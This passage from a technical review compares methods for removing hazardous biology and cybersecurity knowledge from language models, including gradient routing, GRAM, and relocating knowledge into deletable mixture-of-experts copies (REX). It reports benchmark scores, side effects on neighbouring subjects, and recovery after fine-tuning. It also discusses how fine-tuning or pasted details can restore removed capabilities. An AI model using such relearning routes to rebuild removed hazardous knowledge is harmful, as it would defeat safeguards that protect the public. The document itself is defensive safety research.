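Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with complete labels at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell for both filtering and GRAM, while general performance hardly changed. The researchers suggest that small models improve on specialist text mainly by learning ordinary language, which they could learn from general text too, whereas larger models also learn the specialist content, for which general text is a poor substitute.

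This is the best evidence so far that confinement works beyond toy models, but it has several weak points. Every model in the comparison kept virology and lost the other three subjects, so the trend doesn't measure how well larger models lose virology. Resistance to retraining also improved with size, but the attack always used half a million tokens, which is a smaller fraction of the training data for larger models. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients.

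### Units in every layer

SGTM and GRAM reserve units in every layer. In their two unlearning experiments, Cloud and colleagues reserved units only in early layers: the first five of eight in the tree-story model and the first eight of 20 in the virology model. None of the three groups tried to confine a capability to late layers, where the conjecture about the visual system would put it.

One reason to mask every layer is that an unmasked layer can learn a fact from hazardous text and pass it to all later layers through the running state. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with the original form of gradient routing, which masks only some layers, on the Wikipedia task. At the end of training, the original method had about the same losses as a weakly filtered model had a fifth of the way through its training. However, the original method also masks activity instead of parameter gradients,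 so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the unmasked layers.

Two other variants covered every layer but let biology text train some of the matrices outside the reserved units. Both kept more general knowledge than SGTM, but at the same level of general performance they removed less biology knowledge than SGTM or either filter. Hazardous knowledge seems to end up in whatever parameters hazardous text can train, at any depth. To test whether depth matters, a researcher could reserve the same number of units in the first, middle or last third of the layers, mask parameter gradients in the same way each time, and compare leakage.

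### Single facts, behaviour and released models

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) applies a similar idea to narrower targets, assigning individual facts to removable parameters. Roland and colleagues point out that this isolates a large number of facts at one model size, whereas GRAM isolates a few broad subjects at many sizes. Isolating single facts may suit a hazard that consists of particular details, but a developer would have to know in advance which details matter.

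*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The model has two small add-ons, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour, training updates only the add-on to be discarded, and doubles that update to make up for the blocked update to the other. The target is a behaviour, which Orgad and colleagues also found easier to isolate than factual knowledge.

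Anthropic researchers helped write the papers on SGTM and GRAM, but neither paper describes a released model built this way. Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM in production, and they expect that its extra complexity may deter developers. They also don't know whether the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would strengthen or erode the separation between the core and the modules.

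## Can knowledge be moved into removable experts after training?

SGTM and GRAM keep hazardous knowledge in chosen units from the start of pretraining, so they can't help a developer whose model is already trained. That developer could instead add new units to the finished model, move the hazardous knowledge into them and then delete them.

Mixture-of-experts models look well suited to this because much of each layer already consists of separate, removable parts. A router scores every expert for the current token. If $x$ is the token's internal state, the scores are $r(x)=W_r x$, with one row of the matrix $W_r$ for each expert. Only the $K$ experts with the highest scores run, and together they output

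$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }K} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and the weights $g_i(x)$ come from the scores and add up to one. A developer can delete an expert along with its row of $W_r$, and the router will choose among the rest. If a few experts handled all the virology, deleting them would remove the subject.

### Experts do not divide by subject

Ordinary training does not produce such experts. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes an early open model with eight experts per layer, whose router distributed biology abstracts and philosophy papers across the experts in nearly the same way at every layer. *OpenMoE* (2024) found that the router in another early model chose experts mostly by the token itself, sending the same token to the same few experts. *OLMoE* (2024) did find some specialisation by subject in a model with 64 experts per layer.

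More recent work finds that experts specialise in something narrower than a subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts that specialise in tasks such as closing brackets in mathematical typesetting. One expert can also handle many unrelated tasks. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert and sorted them by meaning, using a set of about 50 groups. In the two models tested, an expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with the one group expected for a single-subject expert and the roughly 17 expected for 20 random features.

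Lasy and colleagues give two reasons for this. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so one expert can handle several of them with little interference. Training also usually penalises uneven use of the experts. When a batch of text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts to avoid the penalty.

A third obstacle matters more for hazardous knowledge. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that tokens with similar internal states go to similar experts, because the router's scores are a linear function of the internal state. A passage on making a virus more dangerous and one on ordinary virology probably produce similar states, so a router would tend to send them to the same experts.

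Individual neurons are more specialized by subject than whole experts are. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models and identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each of several kinds of text, including medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds. But the neurons for one subject were in experts that also served others, so deleting a whole expert would harm performance on several subjects.

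Training can make experts specialize by subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) restricted all the tokens in a document to the same limited pool of experts during training. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 1 point, compared with more than 10 in an ordinary model. The experts they kept are therefore nearly enough for the subject, but unlearning also requires the model to fail at it without those experts.

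### Unlearning inside selected experts

The first attempts to use experts for unlearning edited them in place. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began by applying existing unlearning methods to two mixture-of-experts models, and the models' general ability collapsed. They traced the problem to the router. As unlearning damaged the experts that hazardous text normally used, the router sent the text to other experts, which unlearning then damaged too. Freezing the router did not help, because its choices depend on the output of earlier layers, which were still changing.

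SEUF therefore picks the one expert in the whole model that the router weights most heavily on hazardous text. It edits only that expert and its router, with an extra loss that keeps the router choosing it. Qwen1.5-MoE originally scored 41.9% on WMDP and 59.8% on MMLU. RMU alone lowered these scores to 26.1% and 35.6%. When RMU was confined to the chosen expert, the scores were 25.4% and 53.5%, and about 0.06% of the model's parameters changed.

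A control that edited a randomly chosen expert gave mixed evidence on whether the chosen expert held the knowledge. On Qwen1.5-MoE, editing the random expert left WMDP at 35.1%, so the choice of expert mattered. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, editing the random expert gave a slightly lower WMDP score than editing the chosen one (27.2% against 28.6%), though MMLU was also 2.4 points lower. Since RMU can scramble hazardous text from almost any layer, a low score after editing one expert is weak evidence of where the knowledge was. *GRIP* (2026) adds that unlearning can route questions away from the experts that hold the answer without removing their knowledge.

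*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that hazardous text relies on several experts, so editing one may not be enough. It also found that the router may send little retain text to the experts that hazardous text uses most, and retain text can protect only the experts that receive it. Its method edits several experts and gives more weight to the retain tokens routed to them. This kept general ability about 9% higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier method did at a similar level of forgetting. As in SEUF, the edited experts stay in the model.

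### How REX moves knowledge

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) add new experts to a finished model and delete them before release, a method they call REX ("relocating into removable experts"). They tested it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2, which have 40 layers of 256 experts each, and on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 30 layers of 128. They used the WMDP forget set for biology or cybersecurity as the hazardous text and educational web pages as the general text.

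The first step is to choose which experts to copy. For each expert $i$, Jin and colleagues count how often the router selects it on hazardous text and on general text, and take the difference:

$$\Delta_i=f_i^{\text{hazard}}-f_i^{\text{general}}.$$

An expert selected for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones scores only 0.02, while one selected for 12% and 1% scores 0.11. Without the subtraction, the method would mostly copy experts that are selected often for all kinds of text. In every layer, Jin and colleagues copy the eight highest-scoring experts and their router rows, then scale the originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for hazardous tokens, and setting them to zero would badly damage general ability.

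The second step is further training with gradient masking, as in SGTM. Hazardous text updates only the copied experts, and general text updates only the originals. Both kinds of text update the router, while everything else, including attention, stays frozen. On general text, the method sets the copies' scores to minus infinity, so the router can select only the originals. Jin and colleagues expect the hazardous knowledge in the originals to fade because the text that now updates them doesn't reinforce it.

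However, they set the copies' learning rate to zero in four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 on biology. In those runs, hazardous text trained only the router, and the copies contained only what they had inherited from the originals.

The third step trains the router to separate the two streams of text. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of routing weight that goes to the copies, taken over all the tokens in a batch and all the layers. The first routing loss penalises too small a share on hazardous text and too large a share on general text. For Qwen3.5, the two penalties are

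$$6\,[\,0.75-\bar z\,]_+\qquad\text{and}\qquad[\,\bar z-0.02\,]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero. The loss is therefore zero once the copies get at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text.

A copy can receive little weight and still be among the selected experts, so a second loss keeps the copies out of the selection on general text. With $s_K$ as the lowest score that would earn an original expert a place, and $h_{\max}$ as the highest score of any copy, it is

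$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\big),$$

averaged over tokens, with the margin $\delta$ at 0.1. This matters because the minus-infinity rule applies only during training. When the model is in use, the router scores every expert, and nothing labels the text as hazardous or general. The full training loss adds both routing losses to the ordinary error in predicting the next token.

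After this training, the developer deletes the copies and their router rows, then applies a light RMU clean-up to the MLPs of three early layers (layers 5–7 for Gemma 4 on biology and layers 7–9 in the other five settings). The developer can save the deleted experts and restore them for authorised users, much as GRAM's modules can be switched on.

### Scores on three models

The next table compares the original model with the cleaned-up model, first with the copies attached and then without them.

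| Model and subject | WMDP: original | With copies | Copies deleted | MMLU: original | With copies | Copies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 74.3% | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 46.5% | 28.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
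| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 38.9% | 29.4% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 71.9% |

For biology on Qwen3.5, deleting the copies lowered the WMDP score by 48.4 points. Jin and colleagues report an MMLU loss of less than 3 points, which covers only the drop from deletion, from 80.1% to 77.2%. The model had already lost 2.3 points before deletion, so the public version scores 5.2 points below the original model. Most of the losses from removing biology are in neighbouring subjects, but removal can also harm unrelated skills. On Gemma 4, removing cybersecurity lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%.

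Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods that edit parameters in place. Among methods that did not ruin the model, REX had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six settings and was within 5 points of the lowest in the others. RMU scored lower than REX on Gemma 4 biology, at 29.2%.

### How much of the knowledge moved

The scores in the table combine the effects of deletion and clean-up. Before the clean-up, deletion alone did much less.

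| WMDP before clean-up | With copies | Copies deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 81.8% | 62.9% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 79.4% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 76.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 57.9% | 45.1% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 49.6% | 48.1% |

The copies did carry hazardous knowledge specifically. On Intern-S2 biology, Jin and colleagues also deleted the same number of original experts, chosen at random in five separate draws. WMDP averaged 78.9%, compared with 64.3% when they deleted the copies, and MMLU was about the same. But the copies accounted for just over a quarter of the WMDP score above chance on this model, and about an eighth on Gemma 4 biology.

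Putting the copies back raises Qwen3.5's WMDP score from 32.4% to 80.8%, but this 48.4-point gain probably overstates how much of the knowledge is in the copies. Jin and colleagues argue from the gain that the knowledge must be there. That inference is too strong, because the same model scored 62.9% without the copies before the clean-up. The clean-up edits original experts in three early layers. With the copies back, hazardous tokens can mostly avoid those experts and reach the later layers undisturbed, where the original parameters may still supply much of the answer.

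The RMU clean-up alone also accounts for most of the immediate fall in the WMDP biology score. When Jin and colleagues applied the same procedure to the original Qwen3.5, that score fell to 41.6%, while MMLU fell only to 81.8%. Moving the knowledge into experts and deleting them before RMU lowered the biology score by a further 9.2 points and MMLU by a further 4.6.

On Intern-S2 biology, they also removed parts of the training procedure one at a time and deleted the copies without a clean-up. The original model scored 83.4%.

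| Training procedure | WMDP with copies | Copies deleted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 79.4% | 64.3% | 15.1 |
| Copies not blocked on general text | 80.7% | 65.9% | 14.8 |
| No routing losses | 84.0% | 70.2% | 13.8 |
| Gradient masking only | 84.2% | 68.4% | 15.8 |

Jin and colleagues say both additions to gradient masking help move knowledge out of the original experts. The full procedure does leave the least knowledge behind. But deletion lowers the score by about the same amount in every version, and the drop is largest with gradient masking alone. The additions seem to work mainly by weakening the whole model's hazardous knowledge before the deletion. That suits a developer who only wants a safer public model, but it is closer to erasing knowledge than to moving it. Each version was trained only once, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

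According to Jin and colleagues, some hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts because the forgetting there is incomplete, and some is in parts of the model that the relocation doesn't train, such as attention and the MLP that runs on every token. Deleting experts doesn't remove the knowledge in those parts. The method also needs experts to copy and delete, so it doesn't apply to ordinary dense models.

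### Ordinary fine-tuning

REX's clearest advantage appears after further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material removed. For REX, they restored the copies before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterward. They say the router sends any text related to the hazard to the copies during fine-tuning, so deleting the copies also removes whatever the model relearns.

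On Intern-S2 biology, the score after this procedure was 55.0%, compared with 82.0% for the model treated with RMU alone. REX ended with the lowest WMDP score in all six settings, and its cybersecurity scores stayed between 27.3% and 34.0%.

These figures apply to a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies, so they can't put them back. Jin and colleagues tested something closer to that situation by fine-tuning the cleaned-up model without the copies.

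| WMDP biology | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies deleted, before clean-up | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| After clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with copies, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned without copies | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU only, fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

In biology, fine-tuning Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 without the copies returned their scores almost exactly to their levels before the clean-up. This suggests that the clean-up had only suppressed the knowledge, whereas the effect of the deletion lasted. Scores stayed below those levels for Gemma 4 in biology and for all three models in cybersecurity, so the clean-up was harder to undo in those cases.

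This fine-tuning data left out virology, which an attacker would include. The results therefore show how much of the removed knowledge returns by accident, but they don't put an upper limit on how much someone could restore on purpose. Measuring the recovery ratio $\rho$ for REX would require training the public model on hazardous text.

### Which layers separated the text

REX adds eight copies to every layer, so it does not rely on hazardous knowledge being late in the network. The main routing loss depends only on the average share over all layers, so training can separate hazardous text at whichever layers make that easiest. The layers where the separation appears are therefore some evidence of how deep in the network hazardous knowledge is.

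Jin and colleagues measured the share of routing weight that went to the copies in each layer. For biology, the average share on hazardous text rose from 17–27% before training to 65–76% after it, and the copies received more than half the weight at most layers in all three models. For cybersecurity, the average rose only from 15–22% to 35–47%, and the share approached or passed half only in the last layers. The cybersecurity forget set is much smaller, so training was shorter, and the last layers may have separated first. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min likewise found that routing differed more between subjects in later layers.

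The cybersecurity result fits the conjecture that tasks separate late, but it compares hacking texts with general educational pages, which are mostly unrelated to them. Texts on ordinary computer security might well have gone to the copies too. Even the separation from general text was incomplete. On Intern-S2 biology, the copies still received 20.2% of the weight on general text, about ten times the 2% ceiling in the loss.

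Routing also shows only where tokens go. A layer can send most hazardous tokens to its copies even if those copies contribute little to the answer. Jin and colleagues deleted the copies from all layers at once, so their scores do not show whether the late copies mattered more than the early ones.

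## What do neighbouring skills lose when the hazardous one is removed?

After REX removed biology from Qwen3.5, the model scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU. Jin and colleagues split the score by subject and found that most of the loss was in the subjects closest to the hazard. A loss of that size would hardly matter if it were spread evenly over law, history and medicine.

### Losses by subject

When REX removes biology, the ten biology and health subjects account for 57–75% of the drop in MMLU score, though they contain only 15% of the questions. When it removes cybersecurity, four computer-science subjects with 3% of the questions account for 27–46% of the drop.

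These losses are easier to judge next to the loss on the hazardous subject itself. Let $N$ be the score on the benign subjects and $W$ the WMDP score, both in per cent, with 25 expected from guessing. The collateral ratio is then

$$\frac{(N_{\text{before}}-N_{\text{after}})/(N_{\text{before}}-25)}{(W_{\text{before}}-W_{\text{after}})/(W_{\text{before}}-25)}.$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that the benign subjects lose half as large a share of their score above chance as the hazardous subject does. The table lists the scores from Jin and colleagues and the ratios calculated from those scores.

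| Model and removed subject | Neighbouring subjects | Other subjects | Ratio, neighbouring | Ratio, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8% → 58.5% | 82.5% → 81.4% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
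| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4% → 72.1% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7% → 47.3% | 74.5% → 72.7% | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The neighbouring subjects lost between a quarter and three fifths as much as the hazardous one, while the other subjects lost at most 7% as much. This is the direction expected from the image network results, which showed little spillover between faces and objects but almost equal harm for randomly divided classes. The neighbours of a hazardous subject fall between those two cases. REX combines deletion with retraining, so its ratios reflect the effects of retraining as well as shared units.

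The ten subjects include health as well as biology, so some are more closely related to the hazardous skill than others. The most closely related subjects probably lost more than the average of about 20 points.

On Gemma 4, moving the hazardous knowledge into separate experts with REX did not protect neighbouring skills. The model scored 59.8% on the ten neighbouring subjects after REX, almost the same as the 60.4% it scored after RMU, which edits the original parameters. RMU also lowered the WMDP score slightly further.

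An early release of the WMDP paper, from March 2024, already contained subject scores. Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity together from Zephyr-7B, using several older methods and the one that later became RMU. The table includes two of the older methods, SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | College biology | Virology | Computer security | All of MMLU |
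|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 65.3% | 52.4% | 63.0% | 58.5% |
| Early RMU | 29.3% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 50.0% | 57.0% |
| SCRUB | 43.4% | 53.5% | 41.0% | 62.0% | 51.9% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 55.2% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 55.0% | 41.5% |

Early RMU lowered the MMLU average by only 1.5 points and college biology by 0.7, which is one question out of 144. Virology fell by 29.5 points, to slightly below chance. The edit therefore spared college biology but did not separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had accepted in advance that some expert-level science would be lost, but a model that scores no better than guessing on virology is of little use to a medical student studying it.

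Confining the knowledge during pretraining also weakens neighbouring skills. For their Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues report a single average across medicine, chemistry and earth science. With SGTM, the compute penalty was 38%, meaning that the model did as well on these subjects as an ordinary one trained with 62% of the compute. The penalty was 7% for the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and 67% for the strict filter, which also removed articles on the three neighbouring subjects. On general knowledge, SGTM's penalty was about 5%.

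A repeat of the experiment used military and warfare articles as the target, and history, biography and transport as the neighbours. Again, for a given level of performance on the neighbours, SGTM removed more of the target than either filter did, but it also ended training with a higher loss on the text it was supposed to keep. The harm to neighbouring skills is therefore not limited to biology.

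### Damage at a distance

School subjects are a crude measure of how close a skill is to the hazard, and *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) provides a finer one. A language model reduced the biology questions in WMDP to 584 topics, such as the anthrax bacterium. For each topic, a search system ranked the 1,000 most similar articles in English Wikipedia. The language model then wrote five multiple-choice questions from the facts in each article, which gave 352,961 different questions.

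The ten articles nearest to influenza B virus include influenza A. Rhinovirus ranks between 50 and 100, and herd immunity and DNA sequencing rank between 250 and 500. Beyond rank 500, most articles are unrelated to the topic.

Let $\theta$ be the original model, $\theta'$ the edited one, and $U$ a model's accuracy on the questions about one topic. The ripple effect at distance $x$ is the average loss of accuracy over all topics $c'$ at that distance from the target $c$:

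$$R(x)=\mathbb E_{c':\,d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\big].$$

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight did the most damage near the target. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance from the target increased. TAR, which trains the model to resist later relearning, and GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same methods used MMLU and found little harm.

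The benchmark probably overstates the damage to articles far from a hazardous topic. An article can be far from one hazardous topic and close to another, and Rinberg and colleagues count it at both distances. On average, each question appears at nearly eight distances. For example, an article on a plant toxin might rank 600th in closeness to influenza and third in closeness to ricin. The edit targets both topics, so the model loses accuracy on the article because of ricin, but that loss is also counted as damage 600 places from influenza.

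Similar text is also only a rough sign of shared knowledge. The articles ranked nearest to the 2001 anthrax attacks include one on a series of bombings in France, and those nearest to the herbicide Agent Orange include articles on a music album of the same name and the blood orange. In a test of the rankings, people agreed with the search system 85–97% of the time when one article was very close to the topic and the other was distant. When both were distant, they agreed no more often than chance. The broad shape of the curves is therefore more reliable than any single point on them.

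Accuracy fell much less on questions about the nearest Wikipedia topics than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the concepts behind them. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, because the WMDP questions cover specialist matters and the new ones come from an encyclopaedia. On an easier subset of the biology questions, non-experts got 47.6% right without help. A model could lose its specialist knowledge and still answer many questions of that kind.

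### Losses a better method could avoid

Some of the harm to neighbouring skills comes from crude editing. If shared knowledge alone determined the damage, methods that removed the same amount of hazardous knowledge would harm neighbouring skills equally. On Zephyr-7B, SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening removed less of the hazardous biology knowledge than early RMU did, but harmed college biology far more.

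The ripple curves also suggest the method matters. Rinberg and colleagues applied ELM to four models and RMU to two, and each method's curve was nearly the same in every model it was applied to. They infer that the curve depends on the method. However, the models probably learned from similar text, so their knowledge may also overlap in similar ways.

Jin and colleagues provide the clearest comparison within one model. They applied REX's RMU clean-up directly to the original Intern-S2, without moving or deleting anything. The WMDP biology score fell to 33.3%, not far above the 29.6% under REX, but the score on the ten neighbouring subjects fell only from 88.7% to 85.8%. REX lowered that score by 20.5 points, about seven times as much.

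The edit that did less harm to neighbouring skills was also easier to reverse. After the same fine-tuning on general instructions, the WMDP score returned to 81.0% with the RMU clean-up alone, compared with 55.0% for REX. RMU seems to have spared ordinary biology largely because it left the hazardous knowledge in place. Its results on Gemma 4 fit this explanation, since it lowered scores in neighbouring subjects by 21 points there and the WMDP score recovered only to 60.8%. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from two models and two slightly different versions of RMU, but a small loss in neighbouring subjects should make a developer suspicious until someone has tried to restore the hazardous capability.

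Further training can repair some of the damage. The next table shows REX before and after this fine-tuning, which used the full model and ended with deleting the copied experts again.

| Model and removed subject | Neighbouring subjects | WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 66.9% → 72.8% | 32.4% → 42.8% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 68.2% → 76.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 59.8% → 66.5% | 33.6% → 41.3% |
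| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 58.5% → 65.3% | 28.2% → 27.3% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 72.1% → 77.4% | 26.3% → 29.8% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 47.3% → 59.2% | 29.4% → 34.0% |

In computer science, the neighbouring subjects regained 5 to 12 points, so at least that part of the original loss was unnecessary. The hazardous score rose by less than 5 points, and on Qwen3.5 it fell slightly. In biology, the hazardous score rose more than the neighbouring subjects' scores in all three models. The fine-tuning data may account for some of this difference, because Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material but not the computing material, so the models had to recover biology without training on it.

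The choice of retain set may also contribute to these losses. REX uses general educational web pages, and RMU uses equally general text. Ordinary virology is more like the research papers in the forget set than like an average web page, so little in the training protects it. Labelled examples of benign virology would specify more precisely what to keep. But Li and colleagues tried a retain set of ordinary biology for RMU and found that it risked restoring what they wanted to remove.

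### Losses that come from the test

Some of the virology questions in MMLU may require the same facts as questions in WMDP. If so, no method can lower one score without lowering the other. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of both their benign scores for this reason. A lower virology score counts as harm unless the developer considers those facts too dangerous to keep.

Overlap could explain much of the fall in virology scores on Zephyr-7B, but probably not the 20-point losses under REX. If virology supplied a tenth of the questions in the ten biology and health subjects and lost 50 points, it would account for 5 of the 20 points, and the other nine subjects would still have lost an average of about 17 points.

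The shared multiple-choice format explains even less of the loss. Neurons that help the model choose between the letters A to D are used in every subject, so damaging them would lower scores across the whole test, but the unrelated subjects lost at most 2.8 points.

### Knowledge that both uses need

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and kept every article about medicine, chemistry and earth science. The model still lost the equivalent of 7% of its training compute on those three subjects, because biology helps a model to predict them. Crude editing cannot explain this loss, because nobody edited the model or deleted any of its units, and neither can overlapping tests.

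Losing biology probably harms neighbouring skills more than the filtered model's results suggest. Some biology still reached that model through articles in other categories, and Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect filter would have done more harm. The model also used the training time freed by skipping biology to train more on the remaining articles, which would have hidden part of the loss. SGTM's 38% penalty may therefore include some harm that any method would cause if it removed biology as thoroughly, although the experiment can't show how much.

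Roland and colleagues say that when a hazardous capability overlaps heavily with a desired one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. Their example is vaccine production, which requires some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons. Here the hazard lies in the purpose rather than the content, so if a developer sorted texts by purpose, the same laboratory techniques would appear in both groups.

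A boundary of that kind resembles the random division of classes in Dobs and colleagues' control, which produced no separate units. Gradient routing could still force the two sides into different units, as it did for two arbitrary halves of a photograph collection. But that would not make the model safer, because the benign units would also have to learn the techniques, and a user could then ask for help with either purpose. Keeping such knowledge from the wrong people requires controlling who uses the model or what they ask it, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same weights.

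### Hazardous details

Other hazards depend on details that few benign tasks require, such as the production instructions in Li and colleagues' red category. A student doesn't need a production protocol to learn how viruses copy themselves, how vaccines work or why some diseases spread through the air.

Deleting a few such details might be enough, because a complicated task can fail when one necessary piece is missing. Suppose a dangerous project requires ten pieces of knowledge, eight of which belong to ordinary virology. If a developer deletes only the other two, the model can no longer supply the whole plan but keeps its knowledge of ordinary virology.

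A test with one four-option question for each piece would show little change. A model that knew all ten pieces would score 100% before the deletion and 85% on average after it, because it would still know eight answers and guess the other two. The removal would therefore look like a failure. WMDP's questions also cover separate pieces of knowledge, most of them precursors. Lowering the score on such a test to chance requires removing many facts that ordinary virology uses, so developers who use it as a target may make edits that harm neighbouring skills. A test of whole tasks would be a better guide, but publishing one would be dangerous.

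Some evidence suggests that specialist knowledge can be separated from the language around it. When Roland and colleagues switched off GRAM's modules, the extra loss was concentrated in a small number of tokens specific to the subject. As they turned one module's output up from zero to full strength, performance on the missing subject returned to normal, and performance on general text did not change.

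This is encouraging for the rest of the model but weaker evidence about closely related skills. Roland and colleagues' general text consisted of web pages, code and scientific papers from many fields, and they did not report separate scores for medicine or ordinary biology. Their virology module learned from all kinds of virology papers, so the tokens that became harder to predict are likely to include terms that every virologist uses, along with any dangerous details.

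To delete only the details, a developer would have to ask experts to list the missing pieces of a weapons project, and that list would itself be hazardous. An attacker might also find a deleted detail in a published paper and paste it into the prompt, and the model's intact knowledge of virology would help the attacker use it.

### Rebuilding a removed skill

Rinberg and colleagues cite an earlier argument that a model can reconstruct a removed capability by combining fragments of benign knowledge that remain. If so, removing the capability completely would require removing those fragments too.

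In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show how far neighbouring skills can go in an image network, an AlexNet trained on photographs without faces. They screened the ImageNet collection with a face detector, then had two people check the remaining images. They removed any image in which either person saw a human or primate face, or a cartoon of one. This left 662,619 photographs in 736 categories.

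Xu and colleagues then replaced the network's fully connected layers with a new classifier and trained it on the output of the last convolutional layer. In one test, the classifier learned to recognise 204 kinds of object and one category of faces, using 70 photographs of each. In the other, it learned to distinguish 133 people, using 250 photographs of each. They did the same with an ordinary AlexNet that had seen faces during its training on objects, and repeated both tests with a deeper network, ResNet-18.

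| Network | Recognising a face among 205 categories | Telling 133 people apart |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| AlexNet, ordinary training | 93.9% | 65.9% |
| AlexNet, trained without faces | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 96.0% | 59.8% |
| ResNet-18, trained without faces | 92.9% | 65.3% |

Features learned from objects were therefore nearly as useful for detecting faces as features from a network trained on faces, and slightly better for telling people apart. In the network trained without faces, the representations of different faces were less alike, which Xu and colleagues suggest made faces harder to distinguish from objects but easier to distinguish from one another.

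The last convolutional layer of the face-deprived AlexNet also had two filters that responded more strongly to faces than to any kind of object, compared with four in the ordinary network. Their preference was weak. They responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next best category, while the ratio in the ordinary network averaged 3.63. Xu and colleagues trained five more networks without faces and found one or two such filters in each.

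These networks had some experience of faces, because their new classifiers were trained on photographs of them. The first layer of each AlexNet classifier had about 177 million weights, so part of the skill may lie there and not in the features learned from objects. The comparison also sets a low bar, since the ordinary AlexNet had seen faces only in the background of other tasks. Dobs and colleagues identified people far more accurately from a network trained on faces than from one trained on objects. Neighbouring skills can help a network learn a missing one without making it as good as a network trained on that skill.

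Unlearning offers limited protection when it preserves neighbouring skills. If a developer removes a hazardous skill perfectly but keeps all the general features it was built from, an attacker may need only a modest number of examples to rebuild it. Removing those features too would make rebuilding harder, but it would cause the losses in biology and medicine that the developer wanted to avoid.

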